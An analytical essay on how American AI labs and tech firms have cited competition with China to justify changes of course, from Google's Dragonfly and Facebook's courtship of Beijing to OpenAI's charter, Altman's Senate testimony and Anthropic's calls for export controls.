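# US–China competition as a justification for AI labs' changes of course

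## The argument from China and what it has to show

American AI companies often defend their decisions by pointing to competition with China, and OpenAI is a clear example. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away", as Cheddar reported. In May 2025, at a Senate hearing on "Winning the AI Race", Senator Ted Cruz asked him how much a heavy-handed system of prior government approval would harm America's chances of winning. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman answered (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

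The reversal was incomplete. Altman also told the senators that "some policy is good", and Senator Brian Schatz objected that nobody on the committee was proposing European-style preapproval. But Altman himself had proposed a licensing agency, and Fortune (2025) described his new testimony as far different from the old. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he gave the larger reason, that an American-led AI had to prevail "over an authoritarian one".

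The China argument is the claim that a company or government should take some course of action because China would otherwise gain or keep an advantage in AI. American companies have used it to defend faster development, military contracts, giant data centers, money from the Persian Gulf and lighter regulation. Since September 2026 some of them have also used it to set a limit on how far they would slow down. How much of this does the argument support, and do the companies still make it when it works against their interests?

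The companies in question are mostly frontier labs, which train some of the world's most capable AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. The best-known Chinese lab is DeepSeek, whose R1 model startled investors in January 2025. All of them depend on compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialized chips. American companies design the best of these chips, and since 2022 US export controls have restricted sales of them and of chipmaking equipment to China.

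Open-weight models and distillation also come up constantly. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, as Chinese labs often do, so anyone can run and modify it. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a lab pick up some of a rival's progress without seeing the parameters of the rival's model.

In most versions of the argument, the race is to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary. In his testimony, Altman conceded that the term is "weakly defined" and required only human-level work in many fields. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as a system that matches the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable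 than that.

### Five premises

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May of that year, is the fullest statement of the China argument by any lab. In it the company asks Washington to tighten export controls and to stop Chinese labs from distilling American models. That case, and the shorter versions that executives give in hearings, rest on five premises:

1. China is close enough for the pace of American work to matter.
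2. China's government seeks an advantage in AI and would use it harmfully.
3. A lead in AI turns into lasting power.
4. The course that the company proposes would protect the lead.
5. The gain outweighs the cost, and no cheaper means would do.

The premises conflict more than the people who use them admit. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) takes the closeness of Chinese models as evidence that leads in AI do not last, so it makes little sense to give up safety rules for a brief gain in speed. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have kept up by exploiting gaps in the export controls and by distilling American models, and that a government that closed both routes might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". They disagree about why the gap is small, and measuring the gap cannot settle that.

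The premise about China's government combines a claim about what it would do with better AI and a claim that it is racing to AGI, and evidence for one is often used to support the other. Anthropic points to censorship, surveillance in Xinjiang, hacking, and the Chinese army's purchases of commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This evidence bears on the first claim much more than the second. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, goes further and says that the story of a US-China race for global dominance is in significant regards a fiction and that almost all its promoters are in the West. Even if both are right about the race, Anthropic can be right about the repression, and a state can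 do a great deal of harm with AI that is a year behind the best.

Whether a change of course protects the American lead depends partly on whether China benefits from it too. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls that lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it over by distilling models, stealing their parameters or copying research secrets. A lab that speeds up with weak security may therefore help China advance as well.

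Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race to AGI: the other side may win it anyway, it may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI itself. It is just as important to look for less harmful ways to compete. Anthropic's own paper weakens the case for citing China against safety rules, because its main remedies, chip controls and action against distillation, don't require American labs to test their models less.

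Nobody can prove all of this, and the argument doesn't require it, but the doubts compound. If each of the four premises about the world had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 percent. A 41 percent chance of heading off a lasting authoritarian lead could still justify a large expense, but anyone who reasons this way has to take a modest chance that racing ends in disaster just as seriously.

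### Different courses, different evidence

The fourth and fifth premises concern a particular course of action, so a company has to establish them afresh each time it invokes China.

| Course | What has to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing a safety law | The law would slow American labs enough for Chinese labs to gain | Cost of compliance in time, staff and compute |
| Taking Gulf money | The labs cannot raise enough elsewhere, and the deal does not leak chips or influence | Terms of the investment, rival offers, safeguards on hardware |
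| Building data centers | Compute is the bottleneck, and the new capacity serves the lead | Compute on each side, and what the new centers run |
| Military work | The models give armed forces an ability they need against China | Performance in use, and the limits in the contract |
| Slowing down | The lead is long enough to spend and secure enough to keep | Size of the gap, security of the labs, knowledge of Chinese progress |

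To oppose a safety law because of competition with China, a company needs an estimate of the delay the law would cause, and the existing estimates are small. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of concrete safety proposals at perhaps 1 or 2 percent, compared with a roughly tenfold American advantage in compute. That is a rough guess, and it would not cover a strict licensing system that held up every release. Still, the labs seem to accept that some laws would cause little delay. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed an Illinois bill in May 2026 that would require safety reports from AI labs.

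The case for slowing down draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. A long lead over China gives the labs room to be careful, which is why *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ties the pace to the size of the lead. A company that says the lead is too small for a safety law but large enough for a voluntary slowdown should explain the difference.

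### What counts as a lead

At the 2025 hearing, Cruz asked all four witnesses who was winning the race, and each judged it by what their company sells. Altman said the American models were the best in the world, though the lead was "not a huge amount of time". Lisa Su of AMD, a chip designer, talked about chips, and Michael Intrator, whose company CoreWeave runs data centers, talked about physical infrastructure. Brad Smith of Microsoft, which sells software all over the world, thought the winner would be the country "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world".

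Anthropic distinguishes four fronts in the competition: the capability of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and a country's political stability through the economic upheaval. One country need not lead on all four. Anthropic ranks capability first but allows that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy and security services, and by selling cheap AI to everyone else.

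*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) has a longer list, which includes robotics, manufacturing, energy and technical education. It also offers a better test, which is whether a difference in ability changes what one side can do to the other. By that test, China would have a serious lead if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure through software and American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it, but not if it were merely one place ahead on a leaderboard. Drone warfare is a good example, because it also requires minerals, factories and trained units, which a cleverer model does not supply.

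How the US lead is measured can reverse the policy. If it is measured by worldwide adoption, the United States should sell chips widely, and Su warned the senators that countries without access to American technology would turn to something else. But if the lead means having the best models, and compute decides who builds them, every chip that reaches a Chinese lab narrows the lead. The United States can pursue both aims only as long as chips sold to third countries don't reach Chinese labs.

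Parrack also distinguishes a lead in research from a lead in compute. The United States leads by a few months in research and by about nine to one in total compute. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research roughly 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models. On those numbers the United States could give up some of its research lead and win it back, so looking only at the research lead exaggerates how much each week matters.

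### A race without a finish line

Even if the United States is ahead on a clear measure, it may not have won anything. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition has no finish line, unlike the space race, which had one on the Moon. New military technology has usually given its inventor only a temporary advantage, because other countries with the means to build it soon did. Arbel and Tokson think a country could make such an advantage permanent only by using it to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's capacity for AI research, or threaten the rival into submission. If that is what officials mean by winning, they want officials to say so openly.

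They add that the leader's speed can help the follower. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released R1.

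Arbel and Tokson concede that technological leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades because they rest on capital, factories and know-how that is hard to copy. This concession matters because, although ideas in AI leak quickly, the chips needed to exploit them are made with that lithography. China's lack of it is a main reason Anthropic expects the American advantage in compute to hold.

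Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line, and warns that the word "race" wrongly implies one. Its case for a lead rests partly on timing. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws. A lead of a few months would be enough for that, even if the other side caught up afterwards.

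The other part of the argument is that a lead can compound. In January 2025 Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, raised the possibility that because AI can help to build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". More compute allows more experiments and more AI systems working as researchers. These find better methods, which produce better models, which do the next round of research. As progress speeds up, a follower that stays the same number of months behind faces a larger gap in capability. If progress doubles in speed, for example, an eight-month delay represents as much progress as sixteen months did before.

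Arbel and Tokson doubt that this will happen. They argue that returns in technology usually diminish and that hardware and electricity will limit progress, so a competitor will catch up soon after its own systems begin to improve themselves. That is plausible for a competitor with similar compute, but much less so for one with a ninth as much. Their argument also dates from May 2026, and by September Amodei was reporting that AI's contribution to its own development had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He gave this as a reason to slow down.

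The stronger the case that a lead in AI would compound and last, the more dangerous it would be to pursue one. Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage, and they worry about how its rivals would react if they saw that advantage coming. A state that feared for its nuclear deterrent might be quick to attack in a crisis, even if the political scientist James Fearon is right that countermeasures would protect that deterrent from superintelligence.

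### Soundness, belief and interest

Critics often go from saying that the China argument suits the labs to saying that it is wrong, and sometimes to saying that the labs don't believe it. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

The argument has suited technology companies since before the current labs mattered. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recalls that a press photographer captured the notes Mark Zuckerberg brought to a congressional hearing in 2018. His prepared answer to any senator who proposed breaking up Facebook was that "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Abiri attributes the survival of the case against regulation entirely to the interests it serves. That may well explain why the argument is popular, but it doesn't show that the argument is false, since companies sometimes profit from saying true things. When a company benefits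 from the argument, though, it is reasonable to ask for better evidence than the company's word.

In February 2025, Google dropped a promise, in place since 2018, not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote of "global competition" and of the need for democracies to lead, as Fortune (2025) reported. Whatever its motives, the change allowed Google to do work it had ruled out. Whether democracies need Google's models for their defense depends on armies and rivals, and is a separate question from whether Hassabis believes they do.

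Belief is the hardest of the three to establish from outside. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern about the speed of AI is genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A person can be sincerely concerned and also have a commercial interest. The reason a speaker gives in a hearing is also not always the one that changed their mind. When Schatz pressed Altman in 2025 on whether the industry could regulate itself, Altman said no, but added that as he learned more about how the world works, he had grown more afraid that regulation would go too far. That fear would be a reason for light rules even if China had no AI labs.

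## To 2019: American technology firms seek the Chinese market

Google, Facebook and Microsoft spent years trying to do business in China before their executives started to warn about it, so their sincerity is easier to test than that of the newer AI labs. A firm that changed its language because of something it learned about the Chinese government should have done so after learning it, and been willing to lose money over it. If the firm was instead reacting to the loss of the market, the change should have come after the market closed and cost the firm nothing.

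### Google's exit and return

Google opened a Chinese search site, Google.cn, in January 2006 and agreed to censor it. According to the Internet Governance Project, some sensitive searches returned nothing, and others showed a notice that some results had been left out because of local law. Google had decided that the benefits of wider access to information "outweighed our discomfort in agreeing to censor some results", as quoted in beSpacific's *Google Announces "A new approach to China"*.

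In December 2009 Google detected an attack from China that had stolen some of its intellectual property. Its investigation also found evidence that outsiders were routinely accessing the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists. Google (2010) cited both findings, along with a year of tightening censorship, when it stopped filtering its results on March 22, 2010 and sent Chinese users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. Microsoft's Bill Gates and its chief executive at the time, Steve Ballmer, suggested that Google was overreacting, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China, but AI boom helps it keep a window* (2026).

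Google's exit from search in China is the best evidence in this period of a firm learning something and giving up an existing business as a result. But Google kept researchers and salespeople there, and by 2017 it was trying to bring search back.

The new project, Dragonfly, began early that year. The Intercept's *Google CEO Tells Senators That Censored Chinese Search Engine Could Provide* (2018) reported that the search engine would blacklist phrases such as "human rights" and "student protest". It would also link people's searches to their phone numbers, track their location and share the data with a Chinese partner company. Only about 300 of Google's 88,000 employees knew about the project. Work sped up after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met a senior Chinese official in December 2017, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *Google Plans to Launch Censored Search Engine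 in China, Leaked Documents Reveal* (2018).

In the same month, Google announced an AI research center in Beijing. In *Opening the Google AI China Center* (2017), Google's chief AI scientist, Fei-Fei Li, wrote that "AI and its benefits have no borders". She also had a practical reason: Chinese researchers had made up most of the winning teams in the previous three years of ImageNet, a leading image recognition contest. The post did not mention surveillance. Within weeks, MacroPolo asked in *Google China 2.0 and the Ethics of AI Engagement* (2018) whether the center would help empower "the world's most sophisticated surveillance state".

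The Intercept published leaked details of Dragonfly in August 2018. More than 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding an ethics review, and at least five resigned. The White House urged Google to drop the project, but Pichai kept defending it. In October he told a conference that Google could answer "well over 99% of the queries" in China (Meyer, 2018, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Finally Opens Up About That Censored Search Service*). At the same event he had to explain why Google was giving up a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage.

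The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018) reports that a dispute over data stopped work on Dragonfly. Google owned a Chinese web directory, 265.com, and Dragonfly's engineers had been using the searches people typed into it to build their blacklists. Nobody had told the company's privacy team, which read about it in the press and confronted the executives in charge. Google then cut off the engineers' access to the data and moved several groups of them to products for other countries.

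Google took longer to end Dragonfly officially. On December 11, 2018, Pichai told a House committee that there were no plans to launch "right now", and Al Arabiya's *Google CEO Pichai* (2018) noted that he did not rule out a later launch. Employees counted about 900 changes to Dragonfly's code between December and February, according to TechSpot (2019), though Google called the suggestion that work had continued "wholly inaccurate speculation". On July 16, 2019, Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, told Senator Josh Hawley, "we have terminated that". Hawley's office published the exchange in *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019).

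The Beijing AI center closed in the same year. Both of its leaders had left Google by November 2018 (TechNode, 2018). Google has since added a note to Li's announcement saying that the company does no AI research in China.

Google did not attribute either ending to anything it had learned about the Chinese government. It also never announced that Beijing had approved the search engine, and Pichai had written to senators that it was unclear whether Google "would or could" release one. As far as the public record shows, opposition in the United States and inside the company ended Dragonfly before Beijing had to decide. In 2025, more than five years later, Google's executives called for democracies to lead in AI as the company ended its weapons pledge.

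### Facebook's courtship of Beijing

China already blocked Facebook. In 2014 the company allegedly drew up a three-year plan, codenamed Project Aldrin, to enter the Chinese market, according to a letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025). Mark Zuckerberg learned Mandarin, met President Xi Jinping and, in 2016, ran through Tiananmen Square in heavy smog.

Most of what is known about Facebook's proposed concessions comes from Sarah Wynn-Williams, its director of global public policy until the company fired her in 2017. According to Lima-Strong's transcript of an April 2025 Senate subcommittee hearing, she testified that Facebook had built and tested censorship tools with the Chinese Communist Party and, from 2015, had briefed officials on technologies including AI. She said Facebook also pitched its expertise as a way for China to stop relying on American firms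 such as Cisco and IBM.

Hawley, who chaired the hearing, read out internal documents that support some of this. One said Facebook would "agree to grant the Chinese government access to Chinese user data", including data from Hong Kong. In another, employees discussed blocking everything China blocked, calling this a "good way to build trust". Hawley also showed notes from a meeting where a Chinese official asked for action against the page of Guo Wengui, a dissident living in the United States. Facebook took the page down in 2017, and its general counsel later told senators there had been no pressure from China.

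Meta, as Facebook is now called, replied that the testimony was "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". It added that Zuckerberg's interest in China had been public for over a decade and that "we do not operate our services in China today" (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta whistleblower claims tech giant built $18 billion business by aiding China*). Meta did not address in this reply what Facebook had been prepared to offer before 2018. Wynn-Williams countered that Meta has an $18.3 billion business in China. Her claim and Meta's could both be largely true, because Meta can sell advertising to Chinese firms without offering Facebook to Chinese users.

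The documents are better evidence of what Facebook was willing to concede than of what China received. When Senator Chuck Grassley asked what AI technology Meta had handed over, Wynn-Williams suggested that he investigate. Her account of the consequences is weaker still. In *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, Wynn-Williams (2025) argued that DeepSeek built its model on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. The source she cited describes versions of Llama distilled from DeepSeek's R1, so in that case the knowledge passed from the Chinese model to the American one.

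Zuckerberg's language about China changed on April 10, 2018, two years after the run. He was testifying to the Senate because Cambridge Analytica, a political research firm, had harvested the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked what changes to the law would help. Zuckerberg accepted that sensitive features such as face recognition might need special consent, but said that American companies had to be able to innovate in them "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Later in the hearing he called Chinese internet companies a "strategic and competitive threat". His prepared notes for that day included the line about a breakup helping China.

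Facial recognition was a strange example to choose. Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* pointed out that China had three billion-dollar facial recognition companies and the United States had none, largely because the Chinese state backed the technology and used it for surveillance. A consent rule for Americans had little to do with China's lead. If Wynn-Williams is right, Facebook's own engineers had briefed Chinese officials on facial recognition not long before.

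Facebook was still seeking to enter China when Zuckerberg said this. According to VOA's *Zuckerberg Defends Facebook's Approach to Free Speech, Draws Line on China* (2019), Facebook won a license later in 2018 for an "innovation hub" in Hangzhou, but the authorities soon revoked it. Zuckerberg effectively ruled China out only in March 2019, when he promised not to build data centers in countries with a record of violating privacy or free expression.

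In October 2019, Mark Zuckerberg gave a speech at Georgetown University, which Facebook's *Mark Zuckerberg Stands for Voice and Free Expression* (2019) reproduces. He said he had wanted Facebook in China and had "worked hard" for it, but "they never let us in". "And now we have more freedom to speak out", he added. He presented Chinese censorship as a reason for staying out, and he attacked TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, for censoring mentions of protests. But by his own account, he gained this freedom to criticize after China had refused to let Facebook in. In a leaked talk to employees a few weeks earlier, he had described TikTok as a formidable competitor without mentioning censorship.

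### Microsoft stays

Microsoft wanted Chinese researchers as well as customers, and it opened a laboratory in Beijing in 1998. Weise (2024), in *Microsoft debates what to do with AI lab in China*, reports that Gates saw the lab as a way to reach China's "deep pool of intellectual talent". It hired hundreds of researchers and pioneered Microsoft's work in speech, image and facial recognition.

Microsoft adapted Windows 10 into a China Government Edition to sell to the Chinese state. It sold less well than the company had hoped, and new procurement rules then favored domestic software, according to China Money Network's *Microsoft's Strategic Dilemma in China Amid AI Innovations* (2026). That closed part of the market to Microsoft, but its business with private companies continued. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the clothing retailer Shein use its cloud service to handle data under foreign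 rules as they expand abroad.

In early 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the United States should extend its leadership in AI "among other nations committed to democratic values". The Dispatch's *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* noted that he did not mention Microsoft's part in building China's AI industry. Weise reported in January 2024 that Smith and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been debating the future of the company's AI lab in China, and Senator Josh Hawley publicly told them to shut it down. Microsoft offered hundreds of its cloud and AI staff in China the chance to move abroad that year, according to The Decoder. It has also closed several branch offices and considered leaving the country. It decided to stay, and in September 2026 it announced a new head for its Asia-Pacific research and development group in Beijing, as Caijing's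 *微软亚太研发集团主席换届 张祺博士接任* (2026) reported.

Microsoft has a reasonable defense for keeping its Beijing lab open. The lab's work has contributed to American products, and closing it might strengthen Chinese competitors. When the company tried to move engineers out of China, many refused and joined Chinese universities and technology firms instead. Someone who wants democracies to lead in AI could therefore want the lab to stay open. But keeping it open also benefits Microsoft's business, and Smith did not make this defense in his article.

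### A lesson or a lost market

The firms knew about Chinese censorship and surveillance long before they changed their language, which counts against the first explanation. Google had learned about both at first hand by 2010, yet seven years later it was preparing to censor again. Microsoft had run a laboratory in Beijing for a quarter of a century when Smith wrote his article, and it still had not decided it should leave.

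The firms could instead have learned that China was becoming a serious competitor. In 2017 China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to that year. This timing fits Zuckerberg's testimony fairly well, but it doesn't fit Google's decision to open its Beijing center months after the plan came out.

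Losing the Chinese market partly explains Facebook's case, but Zuckerberg had warned the Senate about Chinese competitors before the refusal in Hangzhou. It explains Microsoft's case poorly, because the company began talking about democratic leadership while it still had customers and a lab in China.

Pressure from Washington explains more of the dates. Zuckerberg brought up China when senators were considering how to regulate his company. Google formally ended Dragonfly while President Trump was promising to investigate its "treasonous" links to China, and critics had also attacked it for letting American government contracts lapse while it pursued the Chinese market, as TechNode (2019) reported. A firm under such pressure can seek Beijing's favor and warn Congress about China in the same year. But this explanation is too flexible, since American politicians have pressured technology companies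 over various issues for most of the past decade.

Better evidence would come from a firm that turned down a real offer from Beijing. Google came close in 2010, when it could have kept its search business by continuing to censor, but Facebook never had to make that choice after its language changed. Internal documents from before each change would also help, and senators have demanded Meta's. For now, the available comparison is with firms that still have Chinese business to protect. Microsoft has combined that business with talk of democratic leadership, but Nvidia's account of the race matches its commercial interests. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips and wants to sell them in China, and it has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology.

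This history does not automatically apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither company ran a censored service in China or spent years courting its government, so neither can have turned against China because such efforts failed. But they also did not give up an established Chinese business when they first called for democracies to lead in AI, so those calls are weaker evidence of conviction than Google's exit in 2010. Anthropic's later ban on Chinese-owned customers is better evidence, because it cost the company sales.

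## 2015–2024: From pledges not to race to calls for a democratic lead

Before OpenAI and Anthropic called for democracies to lead in AI, both had said publicly how they intended to act in a race. Readers can use those statements to judge what the companies later said about China.

### What the labs promised

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In April 2018 it published a charter saying it was concerned that the last stage of work on AGI could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

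This left OpenAI a lot of discretion, because the company itself would judge the other project's values and how close that project was to AGI. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI never promised to go slowly, only to give way to a suitable competitor that was close to building AGI.

In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* summarized the clause as a commitment to assisting "other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them", leaving out the condition about values. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but by then Altman (2026) had published *Our principles*, whose five new principles leave the clause out. He expected OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going any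 further. He also promised to be transparent about changes to the company's principles, but didn't mention the clause.

Anthropic began in 2021. Dario Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they didn't feel its leadership was taking seriously the need to build the technology in the right way. In an early 2022 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, he said that safety research needed large models, but "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organizations had. He also said Anthropic shouldn't stir up excitement about the latest advances.

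Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) put some of this in writing that March. The company generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, and began to deploy Claude only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Waiting may have hurt the company, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became famous for it.

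Even so, the wording is softer than a promise never to lead the field. A commenter in an online discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to be near the front but not at it, to avoid speeding up the race. That is hearsay, but it fits what Amodei had said in 2022.

### The pitch of 2017

The China argument is older than any of these pledges. In 2026 the New Yorker reported that Sam Altman had begun telling US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. When asked for his source, Altman said "I've heard things", according to Landymore in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence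 agencies found no evidence of such a project. An official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

Landymore concludes from this that Altman made it all up, but the official's quoted words don't establish that. Altman may have heard a rumor and believed it. China also published its plan for AI that year, and somebody looking for money could have taken it as a sign of a secret project. But an industrial plan is different from a crash program to build AGI, and Altman was asking for billions based on a source he did not name.

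OpenAI's leaders also considered doing business with rivals of the US. Page Hedley, the company's ethics adviser, had suggested an international body to prevent an AI arms race. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, talked instead about playing world powers, including China and Russia, against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, described this "countries plan" as a prisoner's dilemma in which, once some governments were paying, it would be dangerous for others not to. Landymore reports that OpenAI dropped the plan months later, after some employees threatened to quit.

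When OpenAI published its charter the next spring, its leaders had already tried using the idea of a race to raise money. They knew from their own discussions what kind of race they were warning about in it.

In public the company was still reluctant to name an opponent. Eight days after Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors, Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, urged a House subcommittee to keep the United States at the frontier of AI research but did not mention China. He wanted more funded doctoral places, including places for foreign students, and a government agency to measure progress in AI. He argued that American leadership would let the country coordinate the global response to the technology, and he attached the charter to his testimony.

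Clark also doubted that traditional controls could work on AI, because it was software that spread widely and ran on standard hardware. Seven years later, controls on hardware were Anthropic's main answer to China. The change made sense because the best models had come to need tens of thousands of specialized chips, which a government can count and withhold much more easily than it can stop the spread of software.

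### Washington takes up AGI

The US government had adopted much of the argument about competition with China before the AI labs made it prominently in public. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans" and asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The government tightened export controls in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out.

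According to Transformer, key officials became increasingly concerned after ChatGPT's release that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. Two of the research organizations that influenced them, RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about global catastrophes that had also given OpenAI $30 million. The argument for containing China therefore came partly from people who feared AI itself, not only from companies trying to persuade Washington.

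Altman's public position in 2023 was cooperative. In May he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and in June he spoke by video to an AI conference in Beijing and called for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. These remarks are hard to reconcile with a belief that China had been running an AGI Manhattan Project for six years, though someone might want to cooperate with a rival because its project is dangerous.

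The May hearing was the first of six on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six, about 15 hours of testimony, using thematic analysis to group passages by the assumptions about AI that they expressed. Witnesses and senators repeatedly treated the benefits of AI as enormous, its development as inevitable, and American companies as the bearers of American values.

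Leach calls the last of these "AI nationalism". William Dally of Nvidia wanted Congress to weigh national security and the abuse of the technology against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who ran a deepfake-detection company, warned against adopting Chinese-style regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies.

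The study shows what participants took for granted better than it shows who persuaded whom. Leach writes that industry representatives made the nationalist case and senators then took it up, but Coons spoke at the first hearing, before Dally and Gupta testified at later ones. Leach gives representative quotations without counting how often each theme came up, so the study cannot show whether talk of China increased. The count of witnesses is also unreliable. Leach describes ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but the study lists 21 witnesses, eight from technology companies and five more with past or partial ties to the industry.

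What Leach's quotations do suggest is that a lab executive in 2023 did not have to bring up China. Senators were already doing it.

### 2024: the case for a democratic lead

Three essays in 2024 made the case at length. The first, in June, was "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that AGI would be militarily decisive, that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually realize this, and that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted a trillion-dollar program of computing and power infrastructure to win the race. He also complained that American labs guarded their research so poorly that they were giving it to China.

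Aschenbrenner then started a hedge fund with the same name as the essay. It invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers, and Transformer puts its size at more than $1.5 billion. Putting money behind his forecast about AI suggests that he believed it, but the fund could profit from the construction boom whether or not China was racing to AGI.

Altman followed in July with an article in the Washington Post on who would control the future of AI. He argued that there were only two options: a world led by the United States and its allies, or one in which authoritarian governments shaped the technology. His recommendations included better security at the labs and much more computing infrastructure, which OpenAI needed in any case. He still wanted a dialogue with China about norms for AI, but cooperation, the main theme of his remarks in Beijing a year earlier, was now one part of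 a program for staying ahead.

Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace" in October. Most of the essay is about the good that AI could do, but it also contains a plan for dealing with authoritarian states, which he called an "entente strategy" and credited to a draft from RAND. Under this plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build more powerful models quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its rivals. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, then offer other countries the economic benefits of AI in return for supporting the coalition and its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining rivals would become isolated, until they too would be better off accepting than fighting a stronger opponent.

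The plan needs only a temporary lead in AI, but the coalition has to turn that lead into military power before its rivals catch up. Sharing AI widely also makes it easier for models and chips to reach the countries the coalition wants to exclude. The biggest problem is that China's government can read the plan too, and the prospect of choosing between political surrender and facing a superior military gives it a strong reason to race during the first step.

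### Amodei's way of having both

In January 2025 Amodei argued for stricter export controls twice, first in a Wall Street Journal article with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and then in his essay on DeepSeek. Soon afterwards ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, asked him how he had come to this view after warning about racing. He answered that "the two things aren't really opposed."

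He reasoned that a race is most dangerous when the two sides are level, because AI has so much economic and military value that neither can risk stopping. If the United States were two years ahead, it could use perhaps six months of that lead to make its own systems safe and still be in front. American companies can hold each other to safety rules because one law binds them all, but no such law binds both Washington and Beijing. He called the usual argument against safety legislation, that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, "absolutely correct", and his solution was to lengthen America's lead.

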